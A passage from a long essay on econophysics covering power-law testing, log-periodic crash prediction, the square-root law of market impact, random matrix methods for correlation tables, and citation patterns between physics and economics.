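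Maximum likelihood avoids this by choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data the result is Hill's estimator, which economists had been applying to returns since 1991. Clauset and colleagues added a way of choosing where the tail begins, and then two tests:

1. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh, and measure how far it strays from its own fit. The $p$-value is the fraction that stray further than the real data do. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
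2. If the power law survives, compare its likelihood with that of rivals such as the lognormal. The difference has to be large compared with its expected random fluctuation, or else the data cannot decide.

They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the first test, including the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans. The other 17 passed, but for most of these another distribution fit about as well. For the populations of American cities, $p$ was 0.76 and the lognormal fit almost equally well. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave a convincing power law with no plausible alternative.

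McCauley had dismissed the lognormal warning as an old tale about people who judge their graphs by eye, and wrote that a careful analysis avoids such a crude error. But such analyses were evidently less common than he thought. Clauset and colleagues found that previously published exponents for scientific citations and protein networks were incompatible with their own estimates from the same data.

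The difference between a lognormal and a power law matters when someone extrapolates to events larger than any in the data, or takes the power law as evidence for a mechanism such as closeness to a critical point. It may not matter to a network engineer who only needs to know that very large files are common. The risk of mistaking one distribution for the other was relatively low in the work on stock returns, because it had tens of millions of observations, but not in studies of a few hundred cities, wars or recessions.

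### Predicting crashes

The boldest claim in econophysics was that stock market crashes are critical points and give warning of themselves. In 1996 Didier Sornette, Anders Johansen and Bouchaud reported that prices before a crash follow a particular curve, which later papers usually write as

$$y(t) = A + B\,(t_c - t)^{\beta}\,\{1 + C\cos[\omega \ln(t_c - t) + \phi]\}$$

Here $y$ is the price or its logarithm and $t_c$ is the most likely time of the crash. The price wobbles as it rises ever faster towards $t_c$. The wobbles are "log-periodic", meaning that they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time remaining before $t_c$. The length of each wobble is therefore that of the previous one multiplied by a constant factor, $e^{-2\pi/\omega}$. When $\omega$ has its typical value of 6.36, the factor is 0.37, so a 400-day wobble is followed by wobbles of about 150 and 55 days.

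The proposed explanation is adapted from the Ising model. Each trader is either a bull or a bear and tends to copy a few neighbours. As imitation gets stronger, the market approaches a critical point where the traders align, and the danger of a crash grows. Investors who know this stay in the market only if prices rise fast enough to compensate them, so the price accelerates. The theory accounts for the wobbles by also assuming that traders form a special hierarchical network.

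*Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, a 1998 paper by Laloux, Potters and colleagues, described an early and awkward test of the method. One of the colleagues was Bouchaud, who was now criticising an idea he had helped to introduce. In May 1995 Sornette had told another, Jean-Pierre Aguilar, that the method predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds. Aguilar bought $1 million of options that would pay out if prices fell, but no sudden crash came, and he had to trade carefully to avoid a loss. Supporters of the method had advertised a successful bet on the fall of October 1997 without mentioning this failure. The paper gave the predicted date of the crash as May, which *Reply to Johansen's comment* corrected to August. Johansen argued that bond prices did fall substantially, only smoothly. But the theory was about sudden crashes, and a method that also counts slow declines as successes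 is much harder to refute.

They also checked the spacing of the wobbles directly. Between 1994 and August 1997 the S&P 500 had four major lows, separated by 403, 182 and 97 days. Each gap was about half the previous one, so the next low was due after roughly 48 days. It came after 44, in the October fall. The same pattern required another low about 20 days later, but none occurred.

Later tests dealt with three problems, one of which was significance. Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, looked at daily changes in the S&P 500 before October 1987 and found no significant log-periodic component once he left out the final year. Sornette and Johansen rejected this criticism in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*. They brought their collection to 20 major cases and added tests on 20 years of Hong Kong data,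 though they described the problem as still in its infancy. Chang and Feigenbaum (2004), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, still considered the significance and predictive power controversial.

Another problem is false alarms. *On the nature of the stock market* refitted the curve every day and treated each fitted $t_c$ as a forecast. This produced more forecasts than usual before a market fall in April but far too many overall, and the study concluded that the predictive advantage was limited.

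The third problem is fitting the curve, which has seven adjustable numbers. Brée, Challet and Peirano showed in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of these numbers and hardly at all on others. The crash date belongs to the second group, so a curve can follow past prices closely and still leave the number an investor needs almost undetermined.

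*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) examined 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven produced fitted values within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified. The proposed mechanism did worse, because it requires the expected price to rise throughout a bubble, and early fits had violated this condition. However, the method could have predicted the index's fall in the 2008 global downturn.

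Researchers still use the curve. Petrillo (2021), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, rejected a common fitting procedure that first removes an exponential trend, but validated another that withstands Feigenbaum's criticism. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) found that the method gives early and accurate warnings in simulated networks whose failures are log-periodic. When the failures are not log-periodic, the curve can still fit very well and give false confidence. Nobody has shown which case applies to stock markets. McCauley, who defended econophysics on most other points, thought the model had too many free parameters to be falsifiable.

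### The physicists' counter-attack

McCauley agreed with the economists about universality. He put the tail exponents of financial markets anywhere from 2 to 7, and saw no reason to expect universal laws in social behaviour. But he rejected the economists' remedy. He wrote that econophysicists would be safer ignoring economics textbooks than learning from them, because the theory of markets in those books had no empirical basis. He suggested dropping microeconomics and macroeconomics from economics degrees to make room for statistical physics and cell biology.

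He also rejected econometrics. He said economists choose a model in advance and then force the data to fit it by adjusting the parameters, while his group started from histograms and deduced the model. His criticism has some merit, since a badly chosen model can have precisely estimated parameters. But he also stressed that many different models fit the same finite data, especially outside finance, where data are sparse. That is a good reason to compare models formally, as Clauset and colleagues did, but it doesn't support working from histograms alone.

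The financial crisis gave the physicists a better opportunity to criticise economics. In *Economics needs a scientific revolution*, an essay that *Nature* published in edited form, Bouchaud (2008) argued that economists had turned rationality and efficient markets into axioms that no observation could overturn. He argued that the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which assumes normally distributed returns, helped cause the crash of October 1987, when the market fell 23 per cent in a day, because traders relied on it to protect themselves. He also argued that, before the 2008 crisis, banks had priced packages of risky mortgages with models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

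Those were serious failures, but Bouchaud went too far in writing that there was "no framework in classical economics to understand wild markets". Economists had by then been estimating models with fat tails and clustered volatility for 26 years. A fairer complaint is that these models describe wild markets without explaining them, and that much of macroeconomics did not use the models. Bouchaud also gave physicists less credit than his essay's title suggests, admitting that the many physicists whom banks had hired seemed to have absorbed the existing doctrine and forgotten their own methods.

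Kitov (2009), another natural scientist, found the tone unhelpful. In *Does economics need a scientific revolution?*, he replied that physics had won respect through predictions that fit observations, which need no fanfare, "just scatter plots". He wanted better measurement and proposed some relationships of his own. One linked American inflation to the growth of the labour force ten quarters earlier, explained over 90 per cent of the variation in smoothed data, and implied a period of deflation from 2012. Consumer prices instead rose in every year of the following decade, so an impressive fit between two smoothed series had again proved a weak test.

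In his 2026 essay on Mandelbrot, Bouchaud gives a calmer defence of starting from data. He recommends "eye-balling statistics", but says a pattern should hold across different assets, periods and sampling frequencies. He sees the toy models of wealth as a way to find mechanisms that produce Pareto's tail under a wide range of conditions, not as descriptions of the actual economy.

These checks are a large part of why economists and physicists now agree about fat tails, but they can't settle every question. If the true distribution were lognormal, the same misleadingly straight line could appear in every market and decade, and repeating the plot would only make researchers more confident in the mistake.

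### What statistical physicists don't learn

Cosma Shalizi, who developed the power-law tests with two co-authors, had trained as a statistical physicist before becoming a statistician. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?*, a long blog post he labelled a rant, Shalizi (2007) said the four economists were right but had not gone far enough. "Despite the name, statistical physicists do not learn any statistics", he wrote. In physics, experimenters analyse measurements and theorists work with the results. Theorists do analyse simulations, but they can run a noisy simulation for longer. An economist with forty years of unemployment figures has to use better methods to get more out of the data.

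He thought that physicists had learned a second bad habit from universality, which was to assume that details don't matter. He saw the consequences in the minority game, a much-studied toy model in which agents try to be in the minority. The agents' choices look nothing like the choices people make in experiments, and nobody had proved that the difference was harmless.

He argued that the field's real achievements also owed little to physics. They relied on elementary probability, and economists better trained in random processes could have produced them. He wished that econophysicists would use more physics. They kept using random walks, power laws and magnets, and had ignored the economist John Sutton, who took a subtler lesson from thermodynamics. An engineer can calculate the maximum efficiency of any heat engine without modelling its parts, and Sutton similarly looked for limits on the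 structure of industries that hold across large classes of models.

Shalizi also criticized economists. He called their mainstream theory plainly false because experiments show that people neither maximise expected utility nor care only about themselves. But classical physics is also false, since it implies that ordinary matter should collapse in a flash of ultraviolet light. Physicists still learn it because it works well within limits. He thought standard economics was a tolerable approximation where decisions are simple enough, and that anyone able to learn the renormalization group could learn it.

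This seems more convincing than McCauley's position. A migrant who believes the host field's theory is wrong still needs to know where it works, if only to choose a problem where it doesn't. Shalizi was more tentative about why physicists had moved into economics. His guesses were a shortage of academic jobs in physics, the effort of retraining properly, and the excitement of the stock market boom.

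Roehner (2010), himself an econophysicist, raised a different worry in *Fifteen years of econophysics*. Physicists had traditionally succeeded by breaking complicated phenomena into simple ones. For example, eighteenth-century experimenters first noticed the effect of an electric current in a frog's leg, and making sense of it required separating several effects. Roehner feared that econophysicists had stopped doing this and were trying to explain complicated phenomena all at once.

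### Ten years later

Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, found that the field had made important additions to knowledge but still had little influence on economists and policy makers. Ignorance of the economics literature and weak statistics remained obstacles. He added a new criticism, that econophysicists seemed to expect good science to be recognized on its own and paid little attention to policy makers' incentives. He saw openings in areas where policy makers were dissatisfied with economists: online behavior, the role of networks in business cycles, and the measurement of output in a digital economy.

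The title of Bouchaud's 2019 paper, *Econophysics: still fringe after 30 years?*, suggests he agreed that the field lacked influence. By 2026 he was more cheerful, but he was now looking at option traders, risk managers and regulators, who take for granted much of what sounded heretical when Mandelbrot said it in 1963. He wants econophysics judged partly by its usefulness in pricing options, limiting losses and building portfolios, though he is not neutral about these uses, since he works for Capital Fund Management, an investment firm that trades on statistical models. He also warns that the fashion for power laws could become another dogma.

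## Trading costs and correlations: the econophysics that finance adopted

Two results from econophysics do well on Bouchaud's test of usefulness. One is a formula for how far a large order moves the price against the trader who places it. The other is a method for estimating how much of a table of stock correlations is noise. Trading firms adopted both, while academic economists were more selective.

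### Order books and order splitting

Modern stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to trade. A trader can place a limit order, which joins the list at a chosen price and waits for a match, or a market order, which trades immediately at the best available prices. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $50.01 and another 500 at $50.02. A market order to buy 400 shares takes all 300 at $50.01 and 100 at $50.02, so the next buyer has to pay $50.02. Price impact is the average price change that follows a purchase or sale of a given size.

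Order books hold few shares compared with what big investors want to trade. In Tokyo, the amount available at the best price for a very liquid stock is typically only about 0.01 per cent of the day's volume, according to *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025). A fund that wants to buy 1 per cent of the day's volume needs a hundred times that amount, so it splits the purchase into small "child" orders and sends them over minutes or hours. The whole purchase is called a metaorder.

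Splitting makes the flow of orders predictable, because one buy order is likely to be followed by more from the same fund. In 2005 Fabrizio Lillo, Szabolcs Mike and Farmer turned this into a quantitative prediction. Suppose that the number of child orders in a metaorder follows a power law with tail exponent $\alpha$. Two market orders that are $\tau$ orders apart tend to go in the same direction only if they belong to the same metaorder. Long metaorders are rare, but each contributes many child orders, so an order picked at random is more likely to come from a long one. This lowers the exponent by one, and the correlation $C$ between the directions of the two orders falls as

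$$C(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \alpha - 1$$

Checking this properly requires knowing who sent each order, which public data don't reveal. *Inferring Microscopic Financial Information from the Long Memory in Market-Order Flow* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2023) used account identifiers for nine years of trading in Tokyo. It classed traders as splitters if their buys and sells came in runs too long to be random. Typically a quarter of the traders were splitters, and they sent about 80 per cent of the market orders. For Toyota in 2020, $\alpha$ was about 1.62, so $\gamma$ should be about 0.62. Orders 100 apart should then be about a quarter as strongly correlated as orders 10 apart. Across the market, the measured values of $\gamma$ agreed well with the prediction.

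This is better evidence than a straight line on logarithmic scales, because the theory predicted one measured number from another, 18 years before anyone could check. A small weakness is that Sato and Kanazawa used the same model to correct their estimates of $\gamma$ for sampling bias. A related formula consistently underestimated the number of splitters.

### What Kyle's model predicts

Economists already had a theory of price impact. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, one trader knows the true value $v$ of a share, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a dealer sees only the net total $y$ of everyone's orders. A large net purchase suggests good news, so the dealer raises the price. If the dealer adds $\lambda$ dollars per share to the starting price $p_0$, the informed trader expects to earn $x(v - p_0 - \lambda x)$ by buying $x$ shares, and does best with $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$. Competition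 forces the dealer to set the price equal to the expected value of the share given $y$. With normally distributed values and orders, both conditions hold only if

$$p = p_0 + \lambda y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{s}{2u}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the share's value and $u$ that of the uninformed orders. If $s$ is $2 and $u$ is 10,000 shares, a net purchase of 5,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents and one of 20,000 raises it by $2. Impact is proportional to size. It is also permanent, because the price has absorbed real information.

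### The square-root law

Measurements of metaorders give a different curve:

$$\frac{I}{\sigma_D} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V_D}}$$

Here $I$ is the average price change over the metaorder, $\sigma_D$ the stock's daily volatility, $Q$ the size of the order, $V_D$ the day's total volume, and $c$ a constant, often around 0.5. Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and 10 million shares change hands each day. With $c$ at 0.5, buying 100,000 shares raises the price by 0.1 per cent, and buying 400,000 raises it by 0.2 per cent. Quadrupling the order doubles the impact, whereas in Kyle's model it would quadruple.

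Total cost still rises quickly with order size. The price climbs along the same curve during the purchase, so the buyer pays an average of two thirds of the final rise on each share. At $50 a share, the smaller order costs about $3,300 extra and the larger one about $26,700, eight times as much. A fund manager can compare these costs with the expected profit to decide how large a position to take.

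The formula does not include the time taken to trade, which *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) identifies as the deeper puzzle. A large family of models reproduces the square root but implies that a trader who takes ten times as long has about a third of the impact. An effect of that size would be impossible to miss in the data.

Others measured the curve before physicists did. The earliest work that Maitrier and colleagues cite is a 1983 article on trading costs by Thomas Loeb in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, followed by a handbook for portfolio managers. Later studies mostly used the records of a single bank or fund, and their exponents ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, so it was unclear whether the exponent is always one half or varies between markets.

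Two well-known theories implied that the exponent varies. The economist Xavier Gabaix and three physicists from Stanley's group derived an exponent of $\beta - 1$, where $\beta$ is the tail exponent of metaorder sizes. Farmer and three co-authors derived $\alpha - 1$, with the same $\alpha$ as in the theory of order splitting. Both formulas give one half when the tail exponent is 1.5, but for a stock like Toyota, with an $\alpha$ of 1.62, Farmer's gives 0.62.

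By December 2025 Sato and Kanazawa had tested these theories on every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019. They counted each run of market orders in one direction by one trader on one day as a metaorder, and kept the stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. The exchange upgraded its trading system in 2015, so they treated each stock as two cases, before and after the change, which gave 2,299 data points. The mean exponent was 0.489. To estimate the bias from finite samples, they simulated a market with an exponent of exactly one half, using the real timing of the orders but shuffling their directions. After they corrected for this bias, the mean was 0.500.

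Individual traders' exponents also clustered around one half. The tail exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied considerably between stocks, but the impact exponent did not vary with them, which is strong evidence against both theories. The main limitation is that a run of orders, as defined here, only approximates what a trader planned and leaves out purchases through limit orders.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner but agrees. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous orders belonged together and fixed the exponent at one half in advance, so the study tests the square root against other shapes but does not provide a new measurement of the exponent. Still, the case for universality is now much better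 for the square-root law than it ever was for the inverse cubic law of returns.

### Disagreement about the mechanism

Maitrier and colleagues looked inside the metaorders of the 100 most liquid Tokyo stocks. They found that a single child order of size $q$ already has an impact proportional to $\sqrt{q}$, once the market has had time to react, and that this impact then fades as one over the square root of time. If a trader sends $N$ equal child orders at regular intervals, their remaining impacts add up to roughly

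$$\sqrt{q}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right) \approx 2\sqrt{qN} = 2\sqrt{Q}$$

The sum in brackets is 18.6 for 100 orders and 38.6 for 400, so quadrupling the number of orders again roughly doubles the impact. The square root in size and the square root in time together produce the familiar square-root law. The fit is good for up to about 50 child orders, after which the impact levels off.

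They then reassigned the trader identities at random, and the artificial metaorders this created from unrelated people's orders had the same impact as the real ones. They concluded that impact is essentially mechanical and does not depend on what traders know. That conclusion goes a little too far, because in Kyle's model an uninformed order also moves the price as much as an informed one, since the dealer can't tell them apart. The experiment counts heavily against theories in which market participants recognise individual metaorders, but the evidence against Kyle's model comes from the square-root shape of impact rather than from the scrambling.

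Their preferred mechanism is a "latent" order book, made up of trades that people would make if the price moved but have not yet entered. Suppose there are 100 shares for sale one cent above the current price, 200 at two cents, 300 at three, and so on. An order for 5,500 shares then pushes the price up by 10 cents, and an order for 21,000 pushes it up by 20. More people are willing to sell as the price rises, so each further cent requires a larger purchase. But the detailed version of this theory predicts linear impact for small orders, and in real markets square-root impact begins at volumes 300 times smaller than predicted.

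Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, proposed a simpler explanation. Returns are almost unpredictable because people who spot a pattern trade on it until it disappears. If this holds both with and without a particular trader, and that trader has no inside knowledge, then the successive price changes the trader causes must also be uncorrelated. The typical size of their total after $n$ orders is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, like the gap between heads and tails after $n$ coin tosses. When the trader does have inside knowledge, the theory gives a relationship closer to Kyle's straight line.

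Bouchaud and colleagues replied that this confuses a typical size with an average. The average surplus of heads is zero, whereas buying pushes the price up on average. Bonart had tried to connect the two by treating each metaorder as a typical stretch of a steady stream of trading, to which the market has adapted. If so, a metaorder that comes long after the trader's previous one should not obey the law, but in Capital Fund Management's trading records, such metaorders seem to obey it. Bouchaud and colleagues are still checking this result. A follow-up, *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026), continues to defend the assumption that prices would have been just as unpredictable had the trader never traded.

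Bouchaud and colleagues prefer an argument from volume. Imagine that the day's trading consists of $M$ equal metaorders in random directions, each moving the price by $c\,\sigma_D (1/M)^{\delta}$. Variances add, so together they produce a variance of

$$M \times c^2 \sigma_D^2\, M^{-2\delta} = c^2 \sigma_D^2\, M^{1-2\delta}$$

If metaorders cause a fixed share of the day's variance, $c$ can be the same for a stock with ten metaorders and one with a thousand only if $\delta$ is one half. The argument is neat, but they concede that nobody has explained why the share should be fixed.

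The square-root law has also helped with the older puzzle of why prices look random when the direction of orders is so predictable. In *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox*, Sato, Fujiwara and Kanazawa (2026) added square-root impact to the Lillo-Mike-Farmer model and proved that its prices behave like a random walk over long periods.

### How much of a correlation table is noise

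Markowitz's portfolio theory requires the correlation between every pair of stocks. *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, by Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues, used 1,309 days of returns on 406 members of the S&P 500. Those stocks form 82,215 pairs, so there were about six and a half observations for each correlation to be estimated.

To see why this is too few, take stocks that are truly independent and rescale each to a variance of 1. Any portfolio whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has a true variance of 1. In a finite sample, though, some portfolios will by luck have fluctuated less than that and others more. The eigenvalues of the correlation table are the measured variances of a particular set of such portfolios, from the calmest possible to the wildest. For $N$ independent stocks and $T$ days, both large and with $T$ at least as large as $N$, they fall between

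$$\lambda_{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

With 400 stocks, the range shrinks slowly as the data accumulate:

| Days of data | Calmest portfolio | Wildest portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (2 years) | 0.01 | 3.59 |
| 1,600 (about 6 years) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 (40 years) | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 40,000 (160 years) | 0.81 | 1.21 |

The correct answer is 1 in every case. An investor who uses two years of data to search for the safest portfolio will find one that looks about ninety times less risky than it is. Markowitz's method does this search, which is why Laloux and colleagues warned against using it with a raw table of past correlations.

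In their data, pure noise would have given eigenvalues between 0.2 and 2.4. The largest actual eigenvalue was about 25 times that upper limit and corresponded to the whole market moving together. After they adjusted the width of the noise range to fit the rest, 94 per cent of the eigenvalues lay inside it, and the few outside accounted for 26 per cent of the total variance. A simple remedy is to keep those few and replace the others with their average, so that portfolios don't look safe merely by chance.

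The method came from nuclear physics. In the 1950s physicists had measured many energy levels of heavy nuclei but did not know the forces in enough detail to calculate the levels. Eugene Wigner and others therefore worked out what a table of random numbers would produce and looked for departures from it. In *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series*, Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (1999) applied the method to correlations between the price changes of the 1,000 largest American companies, using half-hourly data from 1994–95. Noise would have given the correlation matrix eigenvalues between 0.37 and 1.94. Most were in that range, and the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues also matched the theory, but the largest eigenvalue was about 50.

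They also found some very small eigenvalues, around 0.25, to which only a few companies contributed. They suggested that these companies were uncorrelated, but a strong correlation is more likely. Two stocks with a correlation of 0.75 produce an eigenvalue of 0.25, which reflects the low risk of buying one and selling the other. Averaging away the whole low end of the range therefore discards some real information.

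### Who adopted what

Firms seldom publish the methods their traders use, but there is plenty of indirect evidence of them. Laloux and colleagues worked at a private company, Science & Finance. All three critics of Bonart work at Capital Fund Management, and Loeper works at BNP Paribas. Citigroup, AllianceBernstein and several others supplied records for measuring impact. Institutional investors use the square-root formula to estimate their costs.

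The physicist Imre Kondor helped to organise the 1997 Budapest conference and went to work in a bank shortly afterwards. In Physics Today's *The controversial subject of econophysics* (2009), he recalled, "I never met any animosity at all", but said that academics had reacted very differently.

The physicists published much of their research on impact in a finance journal, *Quantitative Finance*, including Farmer's theory, the main version of the latent order book and, in 2026, the "double" square-root study. But their view did not become standard in economics. Maitrier and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanical origin of impact conflicts with most of the economics literature, which has followed Kyle in attributing impact to information.

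Gabaix is the clearest case of acceptance by economists. He was in contact with Stanley's group by early 1999, when Plerou's paper acknowledged discussions with him. With Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley he published a theory of large price swings in *Nature* in 2003, and a fuller version followed in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the discipline's most selective journals. That version, *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility* (Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2006), attributes the swings to trades by very large funds. The sizes of these trades have a tail exponent of about 1.5. If a trade's price impact grows as the square root of its size, a return exceeds $x$ only when the trade exceeds a multiple of $x^2$, so the exponent for returns is twice 1.5, or about 3, which matches the physicists' cubic law.

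The paper presented this in a form that economists recognised. It began with the economist Robert Shiller's 1981 puzzle that share prices seem to move more than news can justify, and it derived the funds' behaviour as the best choice available to them. This version of the theory won over economists, but its formula for the impact exponent is one of the two that the Tokyo survey later rejected. Researchers in academic finance have continued to study the broader claim that big investors can move prices without any news, which does not depend on that formula.

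Gabaix applied similar reasoning to whole economies in 2011. If a million equal firms each have independent fluctuations of 10 per cent, their total fluctuates by only 0.01 per cent, because the fluctuations mostly cancel out. But firm sizes have a fat tail. If the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third a third, and so on, the total fluctuates by about 0.9 per cent, because the few largest firms dominate the fluctuations. Shocks to individual companies can then contribute noticeably to booms and recessions. Gabaix, an economist, used a power law to answer a question about business cycles that other economists were already asking.

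### Why this work did better

Access to data mattered more than its quality. Only someone who knows which orders belong together can measure the impact of a metaorder directly, and for a long time that mostly meant people inside trading firms or working with them. Data quality can't be the main reason, because traders had started to use the formula decades before the best measurements of impact were made, and the cubic law did not gain comparable use despite the excellent data behind it.

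Modest claims may have helped random matrix theory gain acceptance. It is a mathematical export of the kind Yee defends, and even the four economists who attacked econophysics in 2006 praised it. But physicists have been bolder in their research on price impact, claiming a universal law and arguing openly against Kyle.

Usefulness better explains why firms adopted these methods. A fund has to estimate its trading costs and risks whether or not anyone understands them, and it can soon check its estimates against new trades. This also leads funds to drop methods that don't work. Sornette's crash predictions also promised a profit, but Aguilar's bet on them did not pay off.

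Usefulness to traders did much less for the physicists' standing among economists, who wanted to know why prices respond to trades and what this implies for theories of information. Having an economist, Gabaix, as a co-author was probably decisive there, although one economist is a small sample. It is also hard to separate the effect of his presence on the paper from that of his work, which connected the physicists' exponents to an existing puzzle and to investors' choices. A physicist who had learned enough economics to know which puzzles economists cared about might have done the same.

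## Where econophysicists published and who cited them

Most econophysics appeared in physics journals, which few economists read. Gabaix's article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* was an exception. Counts of papers and citations can partly settle whether economists kept physicists out of economics journals or the physicists didn't try very hard to publish there.

### Twenty years of papers

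Econophysics starts from different assumptions than mainstream economics, so it isn't obvious which discipline it belongs to. Gingras and Schinckus (2012) addressed this in *The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics* by using bibliometric methods to identify the field's core authors and the disciplines closest to it.

In *Growth and dynamics of Econophysics*, Sharma and Khurana (2020) searched the Web of Science, a large citation database, for papers from 2000 to 2019 with the keyword "Econophysics" and kept 1,437. *Physica A* published 739 of them, or 51 per cent. *Physical Review E*, a more selective physics journal, published only 34, but these had a median of 20 citations, compared with 10 for those in *Physica A*. Sharma and Khurana advise econophysicists to publish more in interdisciplinary journals if they want the field to be visible.

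Searching by keyword makes the field look more isolated than it was. A physicist who wants economists to read a paper on trading costs has good reason to leave out the word "econophysics", so the search is most likely to miss the work that reached finance. Sharma and Khurana concede that the small number of papers under this heading leaves out significant work by some authors. They also did not count citations by discipline, so their study can't show whether economists' interest rose after 2008.

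Even a count of that kind could mislead, because the share of citations from economics can fall while their number stays the same. If 20 economics papers and 60 physics papers cite a piece of work each year, economics supplies a quarter of the citations. If the number of econophysicists then triples and the physics citations rise with it to 180, economics supplies only a tenth.

Sharma and Khurana found that the field had spread widely. Researchers at 1,059 institutions wrote joint papers, and China had more of them than any other country. Stanley had 56 co-authors, more than anyone else. The largest group of authors linked by chains of co-authorship had 547 members, or 30 per cent of the 1,834 in the network, and the next largest had about 2 per cent. Much of the field consisted of small teams that had never written with anyone in the largest group.

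### Did the physicists read economics?

Gallegati and three other economists complained in 2006 that econophysicists did not know what economists had already done. In these papers, physics supplied 31 per cent of the references and economics came second with 16 per cent. People who ignored economics altogether would not have cited it that much. But Sharma and Khurana could match only 74 per cent of the references to the database, and some of the authors were economists, including Gallegati, whose references presumably raised the share for economics.

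Citation counts also do not show whether physicists cited the most relevant economics. The Boston group's 1998 paper on the cubic law would count as engaging with economics because it cited a survey of financial econometrics, but it left out the economists who had already published similar tail exponents. The original charge was too broad. The figures are compatible with the narrower charge that physicists knew some of the finance literature but often not the recent papers on their own question.

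### Institutions inside physics

Econophysicists could manage without economics journals because they had nearly everything a discipline needs within physics. Conferences under the new name started in 1997. In 2003 econophysics got its own code in the scheme physics journals used to index papers, which was separate from the *Journal of Economic Literature* codes that economists use. Cambridge University Press published a textbook by Mantegna and Stanley, then one each by Roehner and McCauley. Students could take degrees in econophysics in physics departments. In Poland, for example, the physics faculties at Warsaw and Wrocław set up the graduate courses.

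*Physica A* was the most important journal for econophysicists. Stanley was one of its editors, and its referees understood newcomers' methods and didn't ask for a model of individual choice. It also published the economists' 2006 complaint and McCauley's reply, so economists who read only economics journals would have missed this debate over whether econophysicists read economics.

These institutions let a young physicist spend years on markets and still be employable, which would have been much harder if everything had depended on the approval of economists. The drawback was that econophysicists didn't have to convince any economists. Referees who knew the economics literature would probably have noticed that the cubic law had forerunners, and econophysicists would have had to explain what was new.

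### Staying away or being turned away

Published papers are poor evidence of whether economics journals rejected econophysicists' manuscripts or never received them, because the manuscripts end up in the same physics journals either way.

Some econophysicists submitted papers to economics journals and had them rejected. In *Breaking down the barriers between econophysics and financial economics*, Jovanovic and Schinckus (2016) explain from financial economists' point of view why the work went unrecognised. Economists often see it as purely empirical, with no theory to justify it. Jovanovic and Schinckus think this is mistaken, but they put part of the blame on econophysicists, who often don't explain the theory behind their methods to readers untrained in statistical physics. They list three things the field still needed: a vocabulary both sides could use, models that explain how power laws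 arise, and proper statistical tests for them. An economist refereeing a paper could have asked for the last two without being prejudiced against physicists.

Rejections also mean little without a comparison, since leading economics journals reject most of what economists send them. Aistleitner, Kapeller and Steinerberger, in *Citation patterns in economics and beyond*, cite an estimate that a graduate of a top-ten economics department has a 30 per cent chance of publishing in a top-five journal, compared with 17 per cent for a graduate of a top-thirty department and 10 per cent for one from a department ranked around 100th. In 2014, 55 per cent of the authors in three of these journals had doctorates from twelve American universities. A physicist from Palermo or Fribourg would have had little chance of publishing in these journals even with a degree in economics.

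Econophysicists seem to have excluded themselves from economics journals before economists had much chance to reject them. They sent their papers to physics journals from the start, and they had ordinary reasons to do so. Their next jobs depended on other physicists, and physics journals accept short papers that report a regularity and leave the explanation for later. Rejection then gave those who did approach economists a reason to stop trying. The full economic version of Gabaix's theory came out three years after the short one in *Nature*. Few physicists would have done the extra work when they could publish the short version in another journal.

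Some economics journals were open to econophysics too. In 2008 the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* published a special issue on applications of statistical physics. Its editors, the physicist Farmer and the economist Lux, complained in their introduction of arrogance on both sides. Their complaint fits the published record. McCauley had told physicists they would be safer ignoring economics textbooks, and many economists dismissed econophysicists without learning what they had found. Sociologists had similar complaints about the physicists who took up social networks.

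### How closed is economics?

If economists ignore everyone, their neglect of econophysics says little about econophysics. Citation studies have tested this reputation, and they partly disagree.

Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, examined citations between economics and sixteen other disciplines from 1970 to 2015. They measured the attention that discipline $d$ pays to discipline $d'$ in a given year as

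$$s_{dd'} = \sum_{j} w_j\, s_{jd'}$$

where $s_{jd'}$ is the share of journal $j$'s citations that go to $d'$. The weight $w_j$ is larger for journals that the discipline's flagship cites often, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose economics had only two journals, and the flagship cited the first nine times as often as the second. If the first gave 2 per cent of its citations to sociology and the second 12 per cent, the measure would be 3 per cent, while a plain average would be 7. It therefore describes mainly what prominent journals do.

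By this measure, economics was more insular than political science and sociology, about as insular as anthropology, and less insular than psychology. Economists were also citing other fields more over time.

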